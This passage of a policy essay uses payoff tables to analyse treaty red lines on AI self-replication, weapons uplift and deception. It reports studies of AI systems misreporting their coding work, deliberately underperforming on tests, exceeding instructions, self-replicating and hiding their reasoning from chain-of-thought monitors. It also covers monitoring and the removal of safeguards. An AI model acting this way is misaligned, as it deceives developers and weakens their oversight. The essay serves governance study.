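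A state could also reduce its risk of damage at home by protecting its own networks first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a widely distributed worm could outlast whoever launched it, but that isolating machines and repairing known flaws would still block its spread. Fear of damage at home therefore deters a well-prepared state less than one with many poorly protected devices, so the ban would need enforcement for the well-prepared state.

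### A threshold that everyone would recognise

A ban on the act of self-replication could be a good focal point, because a copy is either running on another machine or it isn't. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that self-replication may be easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a copy and who can authorise one. When Claude installed a Qwen model on another machine, it did not copy itself, so the Beijing text would cover this only if Qwen's abilities were similar to Claude's or greater. Authorisation can be unclear even in routine work. One test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires an agent to keep a service running as demand changes. If the agent starts more copies of itself to do this, its owner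 may or may not have meant to allow it. A rule that also required consent from the owner of the receiving machine would settle many such cases and would cover a state's worm.

A ban on the ability has no comparable threshold. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 16 to 81 percent in nine months, with no clear point at which it became "able" to replicate. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of the trials in which it cooperated but only 15 percent of all its trials. Governments could choose a standard test and a pass mark, but a developer just below the mark would have little reason to think that one more improvement would be disastrous. Barrett and Dannenberg's students stopped cooperating when they faced that kind of uncertainty.

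More testing may not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. The most convincing way to show that a system could survive on the open internet would be to release it there, which would break the ban on the act of self-replication.

An unauthorised copy is easy to recognise as a violation, but by the time anyone finds one, there may be too many others to shut down. To prevent that, governments would have to judge each developer's precautions in advance, and they could disagree about how much protection is enough.

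## Which game fits a ban on weapons uplift

Precautions matter just as much for a ban on weapons uplift, since hardly any developer sets out to sell help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer usually crosses this line by releasing a capable model without adequate safeguards. It gains nothing from a terrorist's success, but weaker safeguards save it money, turn away fewer legitimate scientists and let it release the model sooner. If an attack follows, nearly all of the harm falls on other people.

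Governments have a different mix of motives, since they want to keep such weapons from terrorists but some may want the weapons for themselves. No single game fits all of these motives. Most of the evidence concerns biological weapons, which could cause disease far beyond their first victims.

### What a safeguard is worth to the developer

Whether a developer gains by adding a safeguard depends on four quantities:

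- *s*, the cost of the safeguard, including lost customers and delay
- *q*, the chance of an attack that the safeguard would prevent
- H, the total harm from an attack
- *k*, the share of that harm that the developer bears

A developer that considers only its own interests will pay for the safeguard if:

*s* < *q* × *k* × H

Suppose a safeguard costs 10, an attack would do 100,000 of harm, and omitting the safeguard raises the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. The added expected harm is then 100, ten times the cost of the safeguard. But if the developer bears only 1 percent of the harm, omitting the safeguard saves it 10 and adds only 1 to its expected losses, for a net gain of 9.

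Liability law can reverse this by raising *k*. If courts would make the developer pay for more than 10 percent of the harm, the safeguard is worth its cost. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth 5,000, *k* can't rise above 5 percent, and its expected loss stays at 5 or less. A government can get around this limit by fining the developer for the missing safeguard, whether or not an attack happens. An expected fine of just over 9 would be enough, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the harm from an attack.

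### What companies have paid for

The safeguards have moderate drawbacks. Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more efficient successor that runs a light check of the model's internal activity before a heavier check.

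Anthropic switched on these classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The package also included more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

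The following month, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company expected its coming models to reach "High" capability, meaning that they could give novices with basic training "meaningful assistance" in creating biological or chemical threats. BGR quotes OpenAI's promise not to release such a model until it is confident that it has reduced the risks sufficiently. OpenAI was still treating GPT-5.5 as High in 2026, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Anthropic kept its safeguards against novice misuse on Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that the model fell short of the company's next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons.

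On the figures above, a selfish developer would have done none of this. Perhaps the companies expect to bear more than 1 percent of the harm, because an attack traced to their model could bring ruinous regulation. They may also care about the victims, and the payoffs should include that concern. Or *s* may be small for a company with plenty of money and few close rivals. The last explanation is the least reassuring, since it implies that safeguards would weaken as competition increased.

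So far, Anthropic has instead tightened its restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The stronger restrictions added since then affect scientists more. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can serve medicine as well as weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company could not tell which purpose the researchers it blocked had in mind, and chose to be cautious.

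OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving trusted institutions access to advanced biological abilities that other users would not get. Vetting users this way can let real vaccine researchers through, so a safeguard blocks less useful science and loses fewer customers, though somebody has to decide which institutions to trust.

### How much help the models give

Nobody can observe *q* directly, so researchers measure *uplift* instead, by comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

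*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

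Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect.

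AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and worked through design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The gap between the two studies' results suggests that hands-on skill was still a large obstacle in 2025, and that AI reduced the need for knowledge more than the need for practice.

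Even a fairly large uplift may not make the safeguard worthwhile for a selfish developer. Suppose the chance of an attack without AI is 0.25 percent. If AI makes an attack 1.4 times as likely, it adds 0.1 percentage points, which is the *q* used above. At 2.62 times, the top of Hong and colleagues' range, it adds about 0.4 points, and the developer's expected loss is about 4, still less than the 10 it would spend. For everyone together, the safeguard is worth its cost as long as AI makes an attack at least 1.04 times as likely. Better trials would change neither conclusion if their estimates fell between 1.04 and 2.62, although success at a laboratory task is only a rough guide to the chance of an attack.

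They would matter more for deciding who has crossed the line. The Global Call's example sets no threshold, so faster progress through the early steps might count as crossing it. The Beijing text requires a substantial increase, and it is hard to say whether an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, which might be no improvement, meets that requirement.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more and comes first. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of expert uplift and warns that rigorous trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. The models in both 2026 studies were already out of date when the results appeared. GovAI therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them,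 as Anthropic did in 2025.

### One unguarded model

A safeguard prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. The obvious alternative is an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once it has been released, and users can run it on their own machines, where no company's classifiers can check what they ask. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a few steps of further training can often remove a model's habit of refusing. One skilled team can do this and publish the result for people without that skill to download.

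Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. In biology, the gap has at times been smaller. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

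To see how this affects the reason to comply, take two developers with the same figures as before, and suppose that an attacker will use whichever model has no safeguard. One unguarded model then adds the full 0.1 percent to the chance of an attack, and a second adds nothing. Suppose also that an unguarded developer takes 10 of business from a guarded rival. The game depends on how much of the harm each developer bears:

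| Share of the harm | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | 9 | −1 | −21 | Deadlock |
| 15% | −10 | −5 | −15 | −35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | −10 | −20 | −30 | −50 | Assurance game |

With a 1 percent share, the developers don't want an agreement, because most of the people it would protect are outsiders. Between 10 and 20 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20 percent they are in an assurance game, but at 30 percent each still has to be two-thirds confident that the other will comply. With more developers, each would have to be more reliable than that.

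In every row, P is 20 above S, because once a rival has released an unguarded model, a developer that adds a safeguard loses 10 on the safeguard and 10 in business, and prevents no harm. As in RAND's model, a greater danger doesn't change this gap.

Liability could break the pattern if courts could trace an attack to the model that helped. Suppose that model's developer had to pay for half the harm and the other developer paid nothing. If both were unguarded, each would expect to lose 25, which is more than the 20 it would lose by being the only guarded one. Each would then do best to comply whatever its rival did. But Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace the misuse of a model that people run on their own machines, and few companies could pay such a sum.

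### The reasoning of a new entrant

The American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company judges the model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what is already available. This test takes the other models as given, so it is the comparison between P and S in the table.

Reflection AI tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent, with Beam the highest. The median expert scores below 31 percent. In a separate test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65 percent, two other models refused more than 60 percent, and the remaining ten refused 36 percent or less.

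The company also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial included no experts and had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model would help experts or how much it helped novices beyond an internet search.

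The marginal-risk argument is sound for a single release, but it sets no limit on the total risk from many releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even when each looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each made an attack 10 percent more likely than before, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high, even though no developer would have crossed a line by its own standard. To prevent this, a red line would have to measure risk against a baseline fixed at some date.

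The ban would also have to cover abilities that no open-weight model has yet. For those, the developers can still either all comply or all cross the line. Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written with the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggest releasing such models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even so, GLM-5.3 is among the ten models that refused 36 percent or less of Reflection AI's high-risk requests.

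The most durable safeguard may be to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a user can't easily restore knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues report that this approach held up much better against malicious retraining than other methods, without harming unrelated abilities. But a user could still supply the missing information while running the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes private incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models as "currently limited", as one would expect if *k* is small.

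Closed developers' safeguards still have some value while open models lag behind. They give governments perhaps a year to prepare, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers' orders.

### Governments on both sides of the ban

A large country bears much more of the harm from a pandemic than any company does, so the table's last row fits the United States or China better than it fits a developer. Each would want its own companies to use safeguards if the other country's companies did. Eight of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested are Chinese and most of the others are American, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the weakest links. A small country that bears 1 percent of the harm has less reason to restrain a company that moves there.

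States have already accepted a general duty of this kind. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously required all of them to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

A government's own use of AI is a separate matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they already have skilled people, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, secret data and advanced laboratories. Some government demand is visible. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, reports that one project Anthropic disrupted was a foreign military laboratory's research on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic could not rule out that the work was defensive.

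Refusing such users may only send them elsewhere. Anthropic also describes a researcher in China, with apparent links to military institutes, who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and ran a second model on a private network. That work involved conventional weapons, but a state could also use a model on a private network to develop biological weapons. It would not need to release the model, and the Global Call's example forbids only deployment.

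### The Biological Weapons Convention

States have tried an unverified ban on biological weapons before. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons but allows research for protective and peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and the United States and China have one today.

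The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme, but Moscow did not admit to it until 1992.

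On the obvious reading, the Soviet Union was in a prisoner's dilemma, or at least had the payoffs of a player in one. It could gain an advantage while its rival complied, and nobody could inspect or punish it. Downs and colleagues' point about shallow treaties also fits, because the convention asked little of most members, who had no such weapons, and the member with the most to give up broke it.

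The United States supports the other reading, because it renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might be more useful to poorer enemies. That looks like a harmony game. Most other members of the later treaty seem to have complied too, without inspections or penalties. Fear may partly explain even the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later said that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he visited their former sites in 1991. If the Soviet leaders believed the same, they may have been in an assurance game but lacked assurance that the Americans had stopped.

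The first reading explains the Soviet leadership better. A manager's sincere belief doesn't show what the leaders believed, and they never proposed the inspections that would have tested it. The second reading explains most of the other members. Inspections would have helped on either reading, by exposing a cheat or by reassuring a fearful rival. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and partly to protect commercial and military secrets. Harack and colleagues describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy for data centres.

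An AI model would be easier to hide than Biopreparat was, because it needs neither fermenters nor thousands of staff. Companies' public models are much easier to check. Anyone can send them dangerous-looking requests and count the refusals, as Reflection AI did with its competitors' models, and anyone can download an open model and try to strip its safeguards. Governments could therefore enforce safeguards on public models with modest fines, since they would catch most violations. They have no comparable way to check what a military laboratory runs on its own computers.

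## Which game fits a ban on deception

Outsiders can test a public chatbot for deception, for example by asking it whether it is human or checking whether it keeps promoting one product. It is much harder to tell whether a model is deceiving the company that built it. The incentives also differ, because a company can profit when its model deceives customers, but no company wants to be deceived by its own model.

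The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a red line against systems that pose as human and another against systems that persuade better than human experts, if someone uses them to "manipulate large populations simultaneously". Only the Beijing line covers deception of designers and regulators.

### What companies and states gain by deceiving the public

Suppose a company that deceives its users earns 2 more from them and takes another 2 from an honest rival. Each company that deceives also lowers both companies' payoffs by *t*, because it makes people trust chatbots less. If joint compliance is worth 0, the other payoffs are T = 4 − *t*, S = −2 − *t* and P = 2 − 2*t*.

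| Cost in lost trust (*t*) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 | Deadlock |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −7 | Harmony game |

The cutoffs are at 1 and 4. No value of *t* produces an assurance game, because crossing adds 4 − *t* to a company's payoff whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival doesn't reduce the temptation to cross. Most of the harm falls on users, so *t* may well be below 1, in which case the companies don't want an agreement and a government would have to impose the rule to protect users. The EU has partly done this. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal manipulation.

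Governments have their own reasons to deceive. If two states each run covert persuasion campaigns aimed at the other's voters, each gains *v* from its own campaign and loses *w* to its rival's. Then T = *v*, S = −*w* and P = *v* − *w*, which is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *w* is greater than *v*. Misleading foreign voters need not harm the state that does it, whereas losing control of a dangerous AI system harms everyone, including the state responsible. More powerful persuasion therefore makes an agreement more valuable but no less tempting to break.

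### How well AI persuades

The better deception works, the stronger the temptation to use it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could donate from a £1 bonus. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

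AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, so a persuader would gain most just before a vote or a purchase.

AI can persuade without deceiving, and in these experiments it mostly argued by presenting information. But inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, similarly found that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote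 them. A ban on deception therefore takes little persuasive power from a party with a sound case and a lot from one whose case depends on falsehoods.

### When hiding the persuasion pays

These experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant conversation. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

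The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that steered conversations towards economics. Users in that group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

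An ordinary company would gain little from this and might lose customers. A government, or an owner with political aims, could still want the extra point in a close election. The experiment may understate what such an actor could achieve, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. But they also chose a topic on which they expected people to change their minds easily.

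Shopping offers more opportunities, because the customer has already asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose an e-book from it. Their measure of detection gives a zero to people who noticed nothing and scores everyone else by how many of the books they suspected were actually sponsored.

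| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot sold the most sponsored books when it argued for them, and hiding its intent made it less effective. Suppose a company earns $1 for each sponsored choice. For every 1,000 customers, it would gain $57 by ignoring a rule that requires labels and a warning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It would gain $344 by ignoring a rule against steering customers at all, compared with listing the sponsored books first. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine of just over $114 would enforce the first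 rule, but enforcing the second would take a fine of more than $688.

A disclosure rule, which is less demanding, would also protect people less. More than half of the customers who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Companies might therefore keep to a red line on disclosure mainly because it requires so little of them, which is how Downs and colleagues explain good compliance with shallow treaties.

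Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. This fits the small effect that Velez and colleagues found, though a successful covert campaign would also be hard to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes. That makes enforcement fairly easy for public chatbots. A state's campaign on private messaging apps would be harder to audit, and the state would have no reason to help the auditors.

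### Deception that no developer wants

A developer suffers directly when its model misreports its own work or hides what it can do, because the developer may sell a faulty product or release a dangerous model that it believes is safe. But training can reinforce false reports if a model earns a higher score for appearing to finish a task than for admitting failure. The developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on preventing and detecting deception, and it may spend too little because outsiders share the harm.

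The laboratories' own figures for 2026 mostly show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6 percent rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

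The trend isn't uniform. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, and one class of violations occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it checked. But the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These tests measure different things, so their results don't combine into a single rate of deception.

A good test result may also mean only that the model recognised the test. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its system card warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when researchers instructed it to. Astra was following instructions, and overall it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the Beijing line forbids a system that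 is "able to" mislead its designers consistently about its abilities, and on a strict reading this result comes close to crossing it.

Better checks cost money. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, which the company says comes at "significant compute cost". If a developer expects to lose more from undetected deception than it spends on monitoring, it will pay for the monitoring, and the game is a harmony game.

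### Readable reasoning as a form of restraint

One of the easier checks is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that reading this text gives developers an imperfect but valuable way to notice bad intentions, and that developers could easily lose it. If developers train a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it may keep misbehaving but learn to hide the reasoning behind it. Models with new designs may also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and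 release models.

Keeping reasoning readable could become a form of restraint if unreadable designs perform better. Suppose one of two developers gains 2 by switching alone to an unreadable design, while the other loses 4 because customers, investors and staff leave it. If both switch, neither gains an advantage over the other. Any developer that switches also expects to lose *h* from errors and deception it no longer notices.

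| Loss from weaker oversight (*h*) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −4 | Harmony game |

The game is an assurance game when *h* is between 2 and 4. This range exists because falling behind hurts a developer more than getting ahead helps it. When *h* is 3, a developer should keep its model's reasoning readable if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Joint statements and published measurements could provide that confidence, so the position paper offers a sensible remedy if *h* is in this range. When *h* is below 2, a developer would switch away from readable reasoning even if it knew that its rival would not.

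Developers have since followed the advice only in part. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, refers to Anthropic's practice of not training on the chain of thought. OpenAI measured Astra's readability and published the result, as the paper had recommended, but released Astra even though the result was worse than for the previous model. Forkast reports that Astra's ability to control what appears in its own reasoning rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent on OpenAI's measure. A higher score means that reasoning is less dependable for catching deception.

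Forkast links the loss of readability to *recurrent depth*, a technique in which a model does more of its processing internally, and describes the loss as a tradeoff for greater capability. OpenAI attributes most or all of the loss to other causes. If Forkast is right, OpenAI has traded some oversight for performance, as expected from the table's first row. If OpenAI is right, readability can decline without anyone choosing to give it up, and a promise to avoid certain designs would not be enough to preserve it.

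Progress in alignment may make the restraint harder to sustain. A developer that sees its models misbehave less often will expect a smaller loss *h* from weaker oversight, and if *h* falls far enough, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But some of the evidence that models misbehave less comes from reading their reasoning, so the developer would be giving up a check that its confidence depends on.

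### When a party violates the line by accident

An agreement also has to survive deception that nobody intended. Suppose that one party complies but has a 5 percent chance in each period of appearing to violate the red line. Under a grim trigger, which ends cooperation at the first apparent violation, the agreement has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of lasting 20 periods. If both parties comply but independently face this risk, the chance falls to about 13 percent.

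Accidents do damage in an assurance game too, even without a rule about punishment. Suppose a government is 90 percent confident that its rival is complying, and a real violator would always appear to violate. After one apparent violation, its confidence falls to 31 percent. In the first section's game, it needs two-thirds confidence to comply, so it would cross the red line.

More forgiving rules hold up better after accidents but are easier for a deliberate violator to exploit. The table below uses the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, T = 4 and P = 2. It assumes that only one party has accidents, that these accidents do no lasting harm, and that the game continues indefinitely.

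| Response to apparent violations | What accidents do | What a deliberate violator can do |
|---|---|---|
| End cooperation at the first | 64% chance of failure within 20 periods | Gain once, then lose cooperation for good |
| End it after two in a row | 4% chance of failure within 20 periods | Cross every other period, for about 40 periods on average |
| End it after four in 20 periods | 2% chance of failure within 20 periods | Cross once in 20 periods with a 7% chance of failure |
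| Suspend it for two periods, then resume | Cooperation about 91% of the time | Earn 2.67 per period by always crossing, against 2.91 by complying |

Temporary suspension does best here, because accidents never end the agreement and a party still gains less by crossing than by complying. The suspension must last more than one period, because otherwise a party that always crossed would average 3 per period, slightly more than the 2.95 it would get by complying. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar pattern in their 1984 model of companies that fix prices. A low market price may be a sign of cheating or just of weak demand, so the companies respond with a price war of limited length and then go back to cooperating.

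The parties could forgive more violations if they could tell accidental ones from deliberate ones. One way to do this is to spare a party that promptly reports its own violation, withdraws the model and pays for the damage. If these steps cost the party at least as much as it gained, it can't profit from deliberately crossing a red line and then confessing. Unreported violations could still lead to a suspension. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 could carry such reports.

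These rules don't help if the first violation is a catastrophe. They suit violations that do limited harm and happen often enough to be counted, such as misleading sales advice or a false report about a coding task. If a deceptive model could escape its developer's control, the parties need precautions that work before the first violation, because they may have no later period in which to forgive or punish.

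### Wording the line

A red line to protect the public could forbid companies to deploy chatbots that deny being AI or follow hidden instructions to promote a product or an opinion. Companies choose whether to do these things and auditors can look for them, so the prisoner's dilemma describes the rule well. The Call's wording on persuasion is harder to apply. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI is already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, so whether a company has crossed the line depends on what "manipulate" means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A ban on hidden instructions would capture much of that difference without requiring a judge to decide how fair an argument was.

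*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* also proposes a stricter rule, that an AI system must never present itself as human. A company could break that rule without gaining anything if someone tricked its chatbot. The prisoner's dilemma wouldn't describe such a case, and a large fine would punish unlucky companies as well as those that acted in bad faith.

The Beijing line on deceiving developers describes only what a system is able to do and leaves out what anyone chooses to do. IDAIS softened the line with the word "consistently", which excuses isolated lapses. This matters because companies run their models at large scale. If 0.01 percent of a company's outputs violate the line and it produces ten million outputs a day, it will have about 1,000 violations daily, so a line that counted every violation would be crossed on the first day.

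A payoff table could describe the red line if the line set out duties for developers. These might include testing for deception before release, monitoring models in use, reporting serious incidents and admitting outside evaluators such as METR. If those duties burden a developer less than the deception it would otherwise miss, the result is a harmony game. A further duty to keep models' reasoning readable could produce an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much it reduces performance. The duty to test would be essential, because a rule that only forbade developers to release a deceptive model *knowingly* would reward the developer that ran the fewest tests.

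## What the conduct of developers and states reveals

The payoff tables for the three prohibitions use illustrative numbers, so inferring the real payoffs from what developers and states do would help. They mostly race, but racing is poor evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because parties in an assurance game also race when they expect the others to. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have either kind of payoffs. If a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would always race, and one with assurance-game payoffs would race four times in five because it distrusts its rivals, then seeing the company race raises the observer's estimate that it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs only from 50 to 56 percent.

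### Conduct that would tell the games apart

Some other kinds of conduct would reveal more:

| Conduct | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to stop if rivals do | Likely | Likely | Has no need of the condition |
| Holds back alone | No | No | Yes |
| Pays for checks on itself | Only as part of an enforced deal | Yes, if the checks would reassure rivals | Has little reason to |
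| Keeps to the line unobserved while rivals comply | No | Yes | Yes |

An offer to stop if the others do does not distinguish an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. A party in either game wants its rivals to stop, so by Aumann's argument it would make the offer in both. Refusing to stop alone does not distinguish them either, because complying alone is the worst outcome in both games. A party that does hold back alone is probably in a harmony game, or is giving up very little.

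Accepting inspection is better evidence, since a party with something to hide has more to lose from it. How a party behaves when unobserved would be the best evidence, but outsiders usually learn of this only later, from a leak, an insider who defects or an evaluator with access to a company's internal work.

### Offers to slow down

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

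In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that means this literally prefers mutual restraint (R) to continuing while the others pause (T), as in an assurance game. But nobody could yet verify a pause, so Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer.

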